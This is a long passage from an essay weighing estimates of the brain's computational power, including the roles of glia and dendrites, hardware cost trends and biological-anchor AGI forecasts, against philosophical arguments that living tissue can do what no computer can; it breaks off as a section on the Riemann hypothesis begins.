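Engineers can imitate astrocytes and dendrites in software, but doing so takes computing power. If these parts of the brain do millions of times more computing than people usually assume, a machine that copied all of it might stay too expensive to build for decades. Tim Dettmers drew roughly that conclusion from his estimate of 10²¹ operations per second for the brain. To test it, we need to estimate how much computing a brain with simple neurons and no glia would do, and then how much glia and complex neurons add.

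### Counting the brain's operations

Carlsmith (2020), in *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, consulted more than 30 experts on behalf of the foundation Open Philanthropy. His main approach, the mechanistic method, counts signals between cells. Whatever happens inside a cell can affect thought only by changing the signals that the cell sends to others. A model that gets those signals right can therefore leave out most of the cell's chemistry. The total has four parts:

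FLOP/s = synapses + firing decisions + learning + other signals

When a spike reaches a synapse, a computer can represent the effect by adding one number, the synapse's strength, to the receiving neuron's voltage. Carlsmith's sum for the synapses starts with the number of times this happens:

10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ synapses × 0.1 to 1 spike per second = 10¹³ to 10¹⁵ spikes through synapses per second

At one operation per spike, the synapses need 10¹³ to 10¹⁵ FLOP/s. Carlsmith allows up to 100 operations per spike, which raises the top of the range to 10¹⁷ FLOP/s. One researcher had budgeted 40 operations for the way a synapse's effect rises and fades over time, and Carlsmith left room for complications he might have missed.

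The firing rate affects this sum as much as the number of synapses does. Dettmers used 200 spikes per second. Some neurons can fire that fast for a while, but the brain could not sustain that rate on average, because every spike uses energy. Carlsmith cites a calculation by Peter Lennie in which an average of 1.8 spikes per second would use more energy than the whole brain normally consumes, and 13 per second would use more than the whole body does.

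Each neuron also has to turn its inputs into a decision to fire or stay silent. Neurons are thousands of times rarer than synapses, but a simulation may have to recalculate each neuron's state every millisecond, even when no spike arrives. The cost depends on how much detail the model of the neuron includes. Carlsmith compared several, assuming 10¹¹ neurons:

| Model of one neuron | Operations per step | Length of step | Whole brain, FLOP/s |
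|---|---|---|---|
| Unit in an artificial network | 1 | 10 ms | 10¹³ |
| Izhikevich model, a simple spiking neuron | 13 | 1 ms | 10¹⁵ |
| Hodgkin–Huxley model, which includes ion channels | 120 | 0.1 ms | 10¹⁷ |
| Deep network that imitates a rat neuron | 20 million | 1 ms | 2 × 10²¹ |
| Detailed simulation of the same rat neuron | perhaps 10 billion | 1 ms | perhaps 10²⁴ |

He thinks the Hodgkin–Huxley model is already more detailed than the brain's abilities require, and he uses it for his upper figure. He estimates that firing decisions take 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ FLOP/s, the same range as for synapses.

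Learning is harder to estimate because neuroscientists don't agree on how the brain does it. Many changes, such as growing a new synapse, are too rare to add much computation. Training an artificial network by standard methods takes roughly twice as much computation as a single pass through it, and several experts favoured a similar allowance for brains. Carlsmith allows up to 100 operations per spike through a synapse. But if a model had to update the chemistry of every synapse each millisecond, it would need 10¹⁷ to 10¹⁸ FLOP/s even at one operation per update.

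His overall range is 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ FLOP/s. He thinks 10¹⁵ is more likely than not to be enough to do what a brain does, and gives less than a 10% chance that more than 10²¹ is needed. These are judgements by a philosopher in a field with no consensus. They also assume that the right software already exists, so they leave out the resources needed to find and train it.

Counting parts can also give a figure that is far too high. Carlsmith applies the same method to a computer chip, the Nvidia V100, as if nobody knew how it worked. The chip has about 20 billion transistors and runs at about a billion cycles per second. Allowing one operation per transistor per cycle gives 2 × 10¹⁹ operations per second, but the chip delivers about 10¹⁴. The estimate is 200,000 times too high because most transistors do only a tiny part of each useful calculation. If groups of neurons share work similarly, counting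 synapses will overstate the computing power a machine needs.

A different method compares what brains and computers achieve. In 1988 the roboticist Hans Moravec estimated that a computer could do the work of the retina, the sheet of cells at the back of the eye that begins processing images, with about a billion calculations per second. He scaled this up to 10¹⁴ calculations per second for the whole brain. His estimate agrees well with Carlsmith's range, but Carlsmith gives it less weight because the retina may not be typical of the brain and some recent networks that imitate retinal cells need far more computation.

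### What glia would add

Carlsmith doubts that glia would add much to the computing power needed. There are about as many glia as neurons, and astrocytes, the type with the best evidence for a role in thought, make up only 20 to 40% of glia. If a glial cell took as much computing power to simulate as a neuron, he reasons, including glia would probably less than double the total. Most glial signals are also slow, so a simulation could update them less often.

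His energy argument is more direct. He cites an estimate that a non-neuronal cell in the human brain uses about 3% as much energy as a neuron. If glia did most of the brain's computing on so little energy, evolution should have favoured brains with many more glia and fewer neurons. The argument is suggestive, but energy use is an imperfect guide to how much computing power a simulation needs. A computer may need many operations to work out how a chemical spreads through a cell, even though the spreading takes little energy from the brain.

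Signals that affect whole groups of cells at once should also take less computing power to simulate than signals aimed at single cells. This doesn't reduce the computing power needed for astrocytes by much. Carlsmith notes that an astrocyte can respond locally to a single synapse, although researchers once thought calcium signals always spread through the whole cell.

*Glial Signaling* (2015, last updated 2020), by the forecasting group AI Impacts, similarly estimates that glia increase the brain's signalling capacity "by a small factor", based on the number of glia, the speed of their signals and the energy they use. In one experiment it cites, waves of calcium crossed the glia of rat retinas at about 14 micrometres per second, roughly a million times slower than spikes travel along axons.

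Both accounts are weakest where they go from the number of cells to the computing power needed to simulate them. One human astrocyte may touch hundreds of thousands of synapses, many more than a typical neuron has. If the part of an astrocyte around each of 10¹⁴ synapses had its own calcium level, and a simulation updated every level ten times a second with ten operations per update, it would need 10¹⁶ FLOP/s, ten times Carlsmith's central figure. With 10¹⁵ synapses it would need 10¹⁷ FLOP/s, the top of his range. Nobody has shown that astrocytes must be simulated in this much detail, but "less than a doubling" is a guess about how simple they are as well as how many there are.

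Both pages are older than the astrocyte experiments of 2025 and 2026, which make glia look more important to behaviour without making them look expensive. In the zebrafish, glia add up failed attempts to swim over many seconds. Keeping a running total of this kind for every non-neuronal cell in a human brain would cost very little, even with ten updates a second:

84 billion cells × 10 updates per second × 10 operations ≈ 8 × 10¹² FLOP/s

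That is less than 1% of 10¹⁵. The signal that weakens synapses in the mouse hippocampus acts over tens of seconds, and the astrocytes that stabilise fear memories change their receptors over days. A simulation could update both even less often.

Glia would demand far more computing power if real astrocytes worked as they do in the 2025 memory model by Kozachkov, Slotine and Krotov, which gives each pair of synapses under the same astrocyte its own adjustable link. If each of 10¹⁴ synapses shared an astrocyte with a million others, the brain would have 5 × 10¹⁹ links. Updating each link once a second would take at least 5 × 10¹⁹ operations per second, which is 50,000 times Carlsmith's central figure. But the links are theoretical and nobody has observed them. The evidence from animals still favours a small increase for glia.

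### What complex neurons would add

Dendrites could raise the total much further. Carlsmith worked out how much computation the network of Beniaguev and colleagues does to imitate one rat neuron for one millisecond. Each unit looks back over 35 time steps:

First layer: 1,278 inputs × 35 steps × 128 units ≈ 5.7 million

Other six layers: 6 × 128 × 35 × 128 ≈ 3.4 million

Each of these 9 million steps is a multiplication and an addition, so the network does about 18 million operations per millisecond, or about 2 × 10¹⁰ per second. For 10¹¹ neurons, this comes to 2 × 10²¹ FLOP/s, which is about two million times Carlsmith's central figure and close to Dettmers's estimate.

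This calculation assumes that every neuron in the brain is as hard to imitate as a large cell from the cortex, although most human neurons are tiny cells in the cerebellum. It also assumes that the imitating network is efficient, but the smaller network by Spieler and colleagues needed only about 8,000 adjustable numbers. If each of those numbers takes part in one multiplication and one addition per millisecond, the total falls by more than 99.9%, to about 1.6 × 10¹⁸ operations per second, which is still 1,600 times Carlsmith's central figure.

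Carlsmith credits Dario Amodei, then a technical adviser to Open Philanthropy, with a reason to expect further reductions in the computing required. Dendrites form a tree, so each branch can combine only the inputs that arrive on it. If adding each input takes one operation and computing a response takes ten, a textbook neuron with 1,000 inputs needs 1,010 operations. Dividing the inputs among ten branches, each with its own nonlinear response, raises the total to 1,120. Even with as many branches as inputs, the total would rise only about elevenfold.

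Carlsmith acknowledges a gap in this argument. It compares two models that process all their inputs at every step, whereas his estimate for synapses counts only the spikes that arrive. A neuron with 1,000 inputs that each receive one spike per second gets an average of one spike per millisecond. If a simulation also had to recalculate 100 branches every millisecond, at ten operations each, the branches would add about 1,000 operations per spike. Dendrites would add little computation only if the simulation could skip inactive branches.

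Beniaguev and colleagues suggested testing their result by teaching a neuron a task that a deep network can do, such as recognising handwritten digits. Carlsmith wrote in 2020 that if a single neuron could do tasks thought to require very large networks, that would be very strong evidence against simple models of neurons. One of his advisers, Paul Christiano, was very sceptical that a single neuron could recognise digits. In 2026, the TwinProp experiment trained a simulated rat neuron to classify images and sounds. This makes Christiano's doubt less convincing, but it doesn't meet Carlsmith's condition, because small artificial networks could read handwritten digits by the 1990s. The experiment supports assuming that each neuron needs more computation than a textbook unit, but it doesn't support a figure as high as 20 million operations per millisecond.

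The comparison of human and rat neurons doesn't show how many times more computation a human neuron needs either, because it used the same size of network for every cell. To find out, researchers would have to enlarge the network until it predicted human cells as accurately as rat cells.

### From operations to years

Existing hardware covers much of this range. Figures from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI hardware, imply that a single Nvidia H100 chip, which cost about $26,000 in 2025, can perform 10¹⁵ sixteen-bit operations per second, equal to Carlsmith's central figure. The largest known AI data centre, SpaceXAI's Colossus 2 in Memphis, has the computing capacity of 1.5 million H100s, according to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*. Its peak is therefore about 1.5 × 10²¹ operations per second, three-quarters of what a whole brain would need if each neuron took as much computation as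 the first imitation network. These are peak speeds, and a real program would also need enough memory and fast enough connections between chips.

So even the high estimate describes something people could nearly build now, at absurd expense. Two million H100s would cost about $52 billion and would do the work of one person. What matters for the cost claim is how long it would take for that price to fall. If costs fall by a steady factor each year, the delay is:

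years = log(increase in computation) ÷ log(yearly fall in cost)

*AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye, 2026) gives one possible figure for the yearly fall in cost. It tracks the lowest cost of reaching a given score on five tests of mathematics, science and games. In January 2025, scoring 75% on a test of PhD-level science cost about 30 cents per question. Less than 18 months later, it cost 0.04 cents. Across the five tests, the cost of a fixed score fell about 13-fold per year.

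The price of hardware has fallen much more slowly. Since 2023, the computing power that a dollar of AI chips buys has grown by about 49% per year, according to Epoch AI. The two rates give very different delays:

| Increase in computation | What might cause it | At 13-fold per year | At 49% per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 times | Glia, at the same cost per cell as neurons | 3 months | 1.7 years |
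| 10 times | Glia, with a calcium level for every synapse | 11 months | 6 years |
| 1,600 times | Dendrites, with the smaller imitation network | 2.9 years | 18 years |
| 1 million times | Roughly, dendrites with the first imitation network | 5.4 years | 35 years |

Neither trend strictly applies. The 13-fold figure measures how quickly a result becomes cheaper after an AI system has already achieved it, and nobody has yet shown how to run a brain's computation. Much of the decline also comes from better software, which reaches the same score with less computation. If the work done by dendrites or glia could not be simplified, those savings would not be available, and the delay would be closer to the figure in the hardware column. But that column leaves out software improvements altogether, and Spieler's smaller network shows that they can be large for simulated neurons too.

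The fast trend may not last long enough either. Roodman and Bye found that the cost of a given score falls 75-fold per year at first, but only 4.7-fold per year two years later. At the slower rate, a millionfold fall would take about nine years. *The Price of Progress* (2025) cites earlier estimates ranging from about 3-fold to 1,000-fold per year, depending on the test and the level of performance.

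Zhu (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence*, tracked the posted prices of more than 3,000 models and adjusted them for quality. By this measure, prices only roughly halved each year, so a millionfold fall would take 19 years. The price of a completed task stopped falling because newer models use more tokens to reason at length. Buyers paying for completed work may therefore see a much smaller decline than the test scores suggest.

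Developers can also buy more chips instead of waiting for cheaper ones. The computation used to train leading language models has grown fivefold per year since 2020. At that rate, it would increase a millionfold in less than nine years. But training costs have grown 3.5-fold per year, and over the same period they would rise nearly 50,000-fold, which is more than any company could pay.

Training could lengthen the delays too. A larger network usually needs more data, so the computation needed to train it grows faster than the computation needed to run it. If the data had to grow in proportion to the network, a network a million times larger would take a trillion times as much computation to train. Complex neurons might avoid this problem if learning had to change only their synapses. The rest of the imitation could be the same for every cell of a given type, so engineers would have to train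 it only once.

### Biological anchors

Ajeya Cotra, Carlsmith's colleague at Open Philanthropy, used his estimates to forecast when AI might transform the world as much as the Industrial Revolution did. Her 2020 draft report, *Forecasting TAI with Biological Anchors*, became one of the best-known forecasts in the field. It works roughly as follows:

1. Start from Carlsmith's figure of about 10¹⁵ FLOP/s for the brain, and assume that a machine would need about ten times as much to do the same work.
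2. Estimate the total computation needed to train such a machine. Cotra used several biological comparisons, which she called anchors. The smallest is what one brain does while growing up. At 10¹⁵ FLOP/s for a billion seconds, or about 32 years, this is 10²⁴ operations. The largest is everything that the nervous systems of all our ancestors did during evolution, about 10⁴¹. Others lie in between and rely on how much data artificial networks need as they grow.
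3. Forecast how quickly hardware will get cheaper, how quickly algorithms will improve, and how much developers will spend.
4. Find the year in which a developer could afford each total, and combine the results according to how plausible each anchor seems.

Cotra's median date was in the early 2050s. Doubling the brain estimate to include glia makes little difference to such a forecast, because the smallest and largest anchors are 17 powers of ten apart. A millionfold increase for complex neurons would matter much more, especially for the anchors in which a larger network also needs more data.

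Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, rejected the whole approach in *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines: The Trick That Never Works* (2021). He argued that machines need not use computation as brains do, so the amount a brain uses is a poor guide to the amount a machine will need. A brain runs on about 20 watts, he noted, but nobody would predict that AGI will arrive once engineers can supply a computer with 20 watts. He also pointed out that Moravec had used a similar method in 1988 to predict human-level machines by about 2010.

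Holden Karnofsky, then one of the heads of Open Philanthropy, replied that the report was more useful for setting rough bounds on the date than for picking a year. Carlsmith had already explained why a brain estimate could only set rough bounds. If the only brick bridge you know has 100,000 bricks, you can be fairly sure that 100,000 are enough to build one, but you don't know how few would do. A large brain estimate likewise doesn't show that machines need a lot of computation, so Yudkowsky's objection weakens Dettmers's argument for late AGI as much as it weakens Cotra's dates.

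Scott Alexander's 2026 blog review of the forecast, read aloud in the Astral Codex Ten Podcast's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026), opens by crediting Cotra with correctly expecting that larger networks trained with more computation would keep improving, and with predicting the current AI boom. The date now looks too late to many readers, and much of the later discussion concerned her assumption about how fast algorithms would improve. One commenter on Astral Codex Ten argued that she had relied on the only study then available, which gave a far too low rate of progress, and that nearly everything else in the model was right.

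Another participant suspected that social pressure had kept the forecast respectable. That is hard to test, but Cotra later moved her date earlier for about five reasons, none of which was simply faster algorithmic progress, so the algorithm figure wasn't the only part of the model she could have changed to reach an earlier date in 2020. Neither critic blamed the omission of glia or dendrites.

Cotra has since found that she was too cautious in forecasting much shorter periods. In January 2026 she predicted that by the end of the year the best AI systems would succeed about half the time at software tasks that take a human engineer 24 hours. Within weeks, a new model reached an estimated 12 hours, up from about five, though the estimate was very uncertain, with a range of 5 to 66 hours. By March, she wrote in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026), her forecasts for software engineering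 seemed "much too conservative".

### Twenty watts

The largest AI data centres are approaching a gigawatt, according to Epoch AI, as much power as 50 million brains use. But a data centre does many jobs at once, so the useful comparison is between one brain and the hardware that could replace it. The Colossus 2 data centre is equivalent to 1.5 million H100 chips, and dividing a gigawatt by that number gives roughly 670 watts per chip.

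If Carlsmith's central figure is right, one such chip can match a brain's computation using about 33 times as much power as the brain. At 10 cents per kilowatt-hour, running it for an eight-hour working day would cost about 53 cents in electricity. The brain would still be far more efficient, but the added expense would be too small to matter to an employer. If a brain does 10²¹ operations per second, the same working day would take a million chips and about $530,000 of electricity. Whether the brain's efficiency is an obstacle to AGI therefore depends almost entirely on how the dispute about neurons is resolved.

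Physics gives a reason to doubt the higher figure. Erasing one bit of information at temperature T releases at least this much heat, a limit named after the physicist Rolf Landauer:

E = k × T × ln 2

Here k is Boltzmann's constant, which relates temperature to energy. At body temperature, E is about 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules, so 20 watts allows at most 7 × 10²¹ erasures per second. An ordinary multiplication of two 16-bit numbers erases many bits, and living cells work well above the minimum energy, so a brain could not perform 2 × 10²¹ such operations per second on 20 watts. Carlsmith doesn't consider limits of this kind conclusive, because a physical process can take a lot of computation to simulate without erasing many bits itself. Still, the limit suggests that the deep network does a lot of arithmetic that the neuron doesn't do.

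Training widens the energy gap between brains and computers. Over 20 years, a brain running on 20 watts uses about 3,500 kilowatt-hours, which a gigawatt data centre consumes in under 13 seconds. A training run that used the full gigawatt for 90 days would take as much energy as the brains of about 600,000 people use while growing up. The developer could then run many copies of the model without repeating the training.

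## Could living tissue do something that no computer can?

Cheaper chips would not help if living tissue did something that no program could reproduce at any speed. Some philosophers, physicists and biologists think it does. Their arguments about what a brain can do would, in principle, support the necessity claim or the ceiling claim. Several of their arguments, however, concern only whether a machine would be conscious, and those support neither claim.

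### Functionalism

The opposing view is functionalism, which the philosopher Hilary Putnam developed in the 1960s. Functionalists hold that a mental state depends on its causes and effects, whatever material it occurs in. For example, seeing rain produces the belief that it is raining, which leads a person to take an umbrella if she wants to stay dry. On this view, a machine in a state with all the same causes and effects would have the same belief.

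Philosophers call this idea substrate independence. In *Conscious artificial intelligence and biological naturalism*, the neuroscientist Anil Seth prefers the term "substrate flexibility", because some materials may be unable to support the necessary pattern.

Computational functionalists add that the pattern is a computation. In 1936 Turing described an imaginary machine that follows fixed rules to read and write symbols on an endless tape. An ordinary computer can calculate whatever such a machine can, given enough memory and time. But AGI doesn't require computational functionalism to be true, because even if a brain is not a computer, a computer might imitate it closely enough to do the same work.

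### Replacing the brain cell by cell

Several philosophers have defended functionalism with a thought experiment about gradual replacement. David Chalmers gave the best-known version in 1995. Applied to intelligence, it runs as follows:

1. An electronic part could respond to every input exactly as a given neuron does.
2. If a surgeon swapped the neuron for this part, the rest of the brain would carry on as before.
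3. After the surgeon had replaced every neuron in this way, the person would have an electronic brain and would behave just as before.

Anyone who thinks astrocytes matter can have the surgeon replace those too.

Chalmers was writing about consciousness, and he found it implausible that someone's experience could fade while she went on insisting that nothing had changed. Ned Block objects that this assumes what it sets out to prove. If consciousness depends on biology, it would fade as the cells disappeared, and the person might not notice. Block's objection doesn't affect the conclusion about intelligence, because the thought experiment stipulates that the person's behaviour stays the same.

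A critic of that conclusion has to deny that the electronic parts are possible. Seth describes two philosophers who doubt that they are. Peter Godfrey-Smith argues that electronic parts would inevitably differ from cells in their metabolism, electric fields and precise timing, and that these differences would change how the person behaved. Rosa Cao gives the example of nitric oxide. Because this signalling molecule passes freely through cell membranes, a replacement would have to detect it at an unmanageable number of places. Seth also cites a study suggesting that neurons fire some spikes to protect themselves from harmful by-products of their own metabolism.

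These are good reasons to doubt that anyone could perform the operation on a living person, but weaker reasons to doubt that a computer could simulate a whole brain, because a simulation doesn't have to be compatible with living tissue. It can represent nitric oxide as a concentration that varies from place to place, and a harmful by-product as a number that makes a simulated neuron fire.

The copy would not have to be perfect either. Real synapses often fail to release any transmitter when a spike arrives, and people lose some neurons as they age without losing their general intelligence.

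### Approximation, computability and cost

Seth points out that digital computers can only approximate some brain processes. Voltages in the brain vary continuously, while a computer stores each number with a limited number of digits. Brain processes also involve chance, and in a chaotic system a tiny initial error grows until it ruins the prediction.

An approximation can still be as accurate as anyone needs. When a neuron receives no input, any extra voltage across its membrane fades at a rate proportional to its size:

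dV/dt = −V / τ

Suppose the voltage V starts at 10 millivolts and τ, which sets how fast it decays, is 20 milliseconds. After 20 milliseconds the exact voltage is 3.679 millivolts. A program that updates the voltage once per millisecond gets 3.585. With ten updates per millisecond it gets 3.670, so the error falls from 0.094 to 0.009 millivolts.

Noise limits how much precision the brain can use. If a cell's voltage varies over a range of 20 millivolts and random fluctuations blur it by 0.1 millivolts, the cell can distinguish roughly 200 levels. A 16-bit number can represent 65,536 levels, and a program can add random numbers to imitate the noise.

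Chaos may make it impossible to predict what a particular person will think next week, but an AGI only has to think as well as a person. If someone's neurons had fired slightly differently this morning, they would have different thoughts next week but be no less intelligent.

Some problems are uncomputable, meaning that no program can solve them, however much precision or time it has. Turing proved that no program can determine whether every program will eventually stop on every input. Living tissue could do something that no computer can if it could solve a problem like this, or if thinking relied on a physical process that no program could approximate. Nobody has found such a process.

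A calculation can also be possible in principle but require too much computation in practice. A complete description of 300 interacting quantum particles, each with two possible states, can take 2³⁰⁰ numbers, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰, which is more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. If thinking depended on many particles acting together in this way, an ordinary computer might never be able to simulate it, although a quantum computer might. This would be an extreme version of the claim that simulating a brain takes a great deal of computation, far beyond even the highest estimates for complex neurons.

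In *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World*, Jobst Landgrebe and Barry Smith argue that AGI is mathematically impossible. They say that engineers could achieve it only by emulating the human brain in software, and that no mathematical model can predict a system as complex as a brain. Rapaport (2023), in *Is Artificial General Intelligence Impossible?*, replies that they show only that known methods fail, and that perfect prediction may be unnecessary. People differ in intelligence, so a machine only has to fall somewhere within the human range. He compares this to self-driving cars, which must have fewer serious accidents than human drivers but don't need a mathematical proof of safety.

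Some systems depend on their exact material. Seth describes experiments in which Adrian Thompson used simulated evolution to design circuits on reconfigurable chips. Some circuits depended on where their components sat relative to the chip's power supply, and others on the temperature of the room, so an exact copy on another chip might fail. But one of Thompson's best-known circuits only had to tell two tones apart, which an engineer can do with an ordinary circuit. Evolution may likewise have made the brain's methods depend on its material, but something else might still be able to do the same tasks.

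### Searle's Chinese Room

In *Minds, Brains, and Programs* (1980), the philosopher John Searle imagined himself in a room with a rulebook in English. People outside pass in questions in Chinese, which he can't read. He uses the rulebook to match the symbols with other symbols and passes out answers as good as a native speaker's, but he still doesn't understand Chinese. A computer also only follows rules for handling symbols, so Searle concluded that running a program cannot be enough for understanding. A simulated storm doesn't make anyone wet, and Searle thought a simulated brain would likewise lack the biological causal powers that let real brains understand.

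Many critics reply that the man is only part of the system, and that the whole system of man, rulebook and paper understands Chinese. Searle answered that the man could memorise the rulebook and work outdoors. He would then be the whole system, and he still wouldn't understand Chinese. Searle's critics think the man's head would then contain a second system that did understand it.

The example is also hard to imagine properly. Carlsmith's central estimate for the brain is 10¹⁵ operations per second, and a person doing one operation per second would need about 32 million years to do that many. Intuitions about a man with a rulebook may be a poor guide to something that works so much faster.

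Searle's Chinese Room argument sets no limit on what machines can do, whoever is right about whether the room understands, because he stipulated that its answers are as good as a native speaker's. Atilgan describes today's language models as enormous Chinese Rooms, but this counts against AGI only under Atilgan's own definition of AGI. The comparison with a simulated storm doesn't show such a limit either, because a simulated calculation still gives a correct answer.

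### Penrose and Gödel's theorem

The physicist Roger Penrose argues that brains can do something computers can't. He starts from a theorem that Kurt Gödel proved in 1931. It applies to any system of axioms and rules, F, that is strong enough for ordinary arithmetic and whose proofs a computer could check. Gödel showed how to construct a statement about numbers, G(F), that in effect means "F cannot prove this statement". If F is consistent, it cannot prove G(F), so G(F) is true.

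In *The Emperor's New Mind* (1989) and a later book, Penrose applied this to mathematicians:

1. Suppose that a mathematician's reasoning follows an algorithm, so that everything she can establish is provable in some system F.
2. She trusts her own reasoning, so she can see that F is consistent.
3. She can therefore see that G(F) is true.
4. But F cannot prove G(F), so she has established something outside F, which contradicts the starting assumption.

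Penrose concluded that mathematical insight doesn't follow an algorithm. Because the known laws of physics seem computable, he proposed that brains use laws not yet discovered. He and the anaesthetist Stuart Hameroff suggested that quantum states collapse in an uncomputable way inside microtubules, protein tubes that help cells keep their shape.

The argument depends on the mathematician knowing that her own reasoning is consistent. Real mathematicians can be wrong about this. Gottlob Frege spent years deriving arithmetic from axioms that Bertrand Russell then showed to be contradictory. A system that captured everything a brain can establish would also be far too complicated for the brain's owner to check. Putnam pointed out that she can show only that if F is consistent, then its Gödel sentence G(F) is true, and F can prove that too.

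Penrose answered that mathematicians can correct their mistakes, and that he was concerned with what they can establish in principle. But we learn little about real brains from an ideal mathematician who never makes a lasting mistake. Like people, a machine can guess, adopt new axioms and sometimes be wrong.

The physics is doubtful too. In 2000 Max Tegmark calculated that the kind of quantum states Penrose and Hameroff's theory requires would last at most about 10⁻¹³ seconds in a warm brain, roughly a ten-billionth of the duration of a spike. Hameroff and his colleagues disputed his assumptions and calculated much longer times. Even if brains use quantum effects, Penrose's argument would still depend on undiscovered physics, because standard quantum mechanics is computable.

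Kirkpatrick (2025), in *Minding the gap between artificial and human computers*, likewise argues that mathematicians prove theorems outside the logic of computers. Goodstein's theorem is a well-known theorem that cannot be proved from the usual axioms of arithmetic. It says that certain sequences of whole numbers always reach zero eventually, even though they can grow enormously first. Mathematicians prove it with the stronger axioms of set theory, which computers can also use.

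### Does intelligence require a living organism?

The biologist Johannes Jaeger and his colleagues argue that only living things can work out what is relevant to them. Roli, Jaeger and Kauffman (2022), in *How Organisms Come to Know the World*, use this to argue against AGI. They start from affordances, the opportunities and obstacles that a situation presents to something with goals. A chair is for sitting on, but someone trapped in a burning room might use it to break a window. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

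1. General intelligence requires an ability to find and use new affordances.
2. Nobody can list all the possible uses of an object in advance, because they depend on the situation and on the user's goals.
3. An algorithm can work only with possibilities that someone has defined for it, directly or indirectly.
4. Organisms can go beyond such definitions because they build and maintain themselves, and so have needs and goals of their own.
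5. True AGI is therefore impossible on a computer, even one that controls a robot.

In *Naturalizing relevance realization*, Jaeger, Riedl and colleagues (2024) extend the argument to all cognition. A living cell's enzymes help make the materials for more enzymes, so each part depends on the others. A cell that stops maintaining itself dies, which makes some things good for it and others bad. Even a bacterium swims towards food and away from poison. They argue that a program would have to search for whatever was relevant, but would first have to decide where to search. That decision is also a question about relevance, so it would require another search, and so on without end.

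The weak point in this argument is the claim that an algorithm needs someone to define the possibilities. The 26 letters of English can form an unlimited number of sentences, so a program that writes English can describe a use for a chair that nobody has listed. Whether it chooses a good use depends on how well it has learned.

The endless search can also be avoided. Jaeger and colleagues say that bacteria came to tell good from bad through trial and error over countless generations. Training a network is also trial and error, and it makes the network respond to useful features without anyone listing them. Jaeger and colleagues object that a machine's goals always come from outside. That may be a reason not to call the machine an agent, but people often do excellent work towards goals that an employer has chosen.

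Roli and colleagues also argue, citing Penrose, that mathematical insight is not algorithmic. They quote the mathematician Andrew Wiles, who compared his work on Fermat's Last Theorem to stumbling around a dark room until he found the light switch. But programs also search by trial and error, and AI systems now prove theorems that mathematicians had long failed to prove.

Roli and colleagues say that an AI system's actions don't arise from the history of its internal organisation. A commenter on LessWrong's *Thoughts on paper How Organisms Come to Know the World* objected that a language model's weights are a record of its training.

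It is also unclear why cognitive work should require self-maintenance. Galois compares AGI with the car, which took over the work of horses even though cars don't feed themselves, heal or reproduce as horses do.

Jaeger and colleagues concede that algorithms can approximate or mimic what organisms do, but deny that algorithms can capture it completely. In *Artificial intelligence is algorithmic mimicry* (2023), Jaeger similarly writes that AGI that goes beyond mimicry is extremely unlikely in the current framework of AI research. But a machine that only mimicked people, and did so slightly imperfectly, might still do all their work.

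In *A Matter of Time* (2026), a more recent paper in this tradition, López-Díaz and Gershenson also say that organisms have purposes of their own, while people assign purposes to ordinary machines. But they don't think this difference alone separates every organism from every possible machine. They propose tests for agency that researchers could apply to artificial systems as well as cells.

### Seth's biological naturalism

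Seth argues that consciousness probably occurs only in living systems. Cells constantly rebuild themselves, unlike a car factory, which makes cars rather than rebuilding itself. He thinks perception consists of the brain's predictions about the causes of its sensory signals, and that brains evolved to make predictions because doing so helped keep the body alive. Each neuron also has to keep itself alive. He therefore doubts that anyone can separate a brain's software from its hardware, and thinks a conscious machine would probably have to be alive in some sense.

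In *Defining Biological Naturalism*, a commentary on Seth's article, Kleiner replies that most of the properties Seth discusses might not be unique to living systems. In *Do Computers Have the Wrong "Substrate" for Consciousness?*, the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel finds it unclear which property computers lack and why it matters.

Seth's conclusions about intelligence are much weaker. He accepts that a sufficiently accurate simulation of intelligence may count as real intelligence. He also allows that some forms of intelligence might depend on biological processes that computers can never simulate well enough, and cites the biologist Michael Levin, who argues for this. But Seth doesn't say which tasks would require such processes.

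He notes that current AI struggles with some abilities that seem connected to consciousness in people, such as learning from little data and dealing with unfamiliar situations. If those abilities required consciousness, his argument would apply to intelligence after all. But he thinks it reasonable that engineers could build useful functions like these with methods different enough from the brain's to keep the risk of creating consciousness low.

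### What a ceiling claim would need

A convincing claim that living tissue can do something no computer can would name the task, identify a biological mechanism that the task requires, and explain why no other mechanism could do the same job. Nobody could test the claim if it named no task, and engineers might find another mechanism that works if it gave no reason to rule out alternatives.

| Source | Task | Biological mechanism | Why nothing else would do |
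|---|---|---|---|
| Searle | None | The brain's causal powers | Programs only handle symbols |
| Penrose | Seeing that certain unprovable statements are true | Uncomputable quantum collapse in neurons | Gödel's theorem |
| Landgrebe and Smith | Mastering language | The brain's complexity | No known mathematics can predict complex systems |
| Roli and colleagues | Finding new uses for things | Self-maintenance | Nobody can list the uses in advance |
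| Atilgan | Deciding which problems matter | The body's regulation of its own needs | Digital systems have no such needs |
| Seth | None | Metabolism and self-production | Simulations might never be accurate enough |

Penrose, and Roli and colleagues, come closest to showing that living tissue can do something no computer can. Each names a definite task, proposes a mechanism and argues that computers can't do the task, but both fail on the last point. Penrose's argument from Gödel's theorem works only if mathematicians can know that their own reasoning is consistent. Roli and colleagues' argument fails because a program can find new uses for things without a list of possible uses.

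Landgrebe and Smith name the task easiest to test, but their appeal to complexity is too general to count as a mechanism, since the weather is complex too. Atilgan says general intelligence means deciding which problems matter despite tiredness, emotional pressure and competing bodily needs. A robot with a low battery and several deadlines also has to set priorities, and Atilgan gives no reason why software could not do this well.

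An experiment could provide better evidence than any of these arguments. Researchers could give living brain tissue a task and compare its performance with that of simulations with increasing biological detail. If the simulations stopped improving while the tissue was still clearly better, and nobody could find another program that did the task, there would be a serious case that living tissue can do something no computer can.

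## What can AI systems without any of this biology do?

Today's leading AI systems consist of simple artificial units running on ordinary chips, and developers train them in months. Companies have disclosed no glia-like parts in their designs, and DeepSeek's published V4 models have none. If an ability required glia, elaborate dendrites or a childhood of many years, these systems should lack it.

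### Proving the Riemann hypothesis

The Riemann hypothesis dates from 1859 and concerns the zeta function, which for any number s greater than 1 is this endless sum:

ζ(s) = 1 + 1/2ˢ + 1/3ˢ + 1/4ˢ + …

Mathematicians extend the function to complex numbers, which have a real and an imaginary part. The hypothesis is that, apart from some well-understood exceptions, the function equals zero only where the real part is ½. If so, the prime numbers stay about as close to their average spacing as possible.

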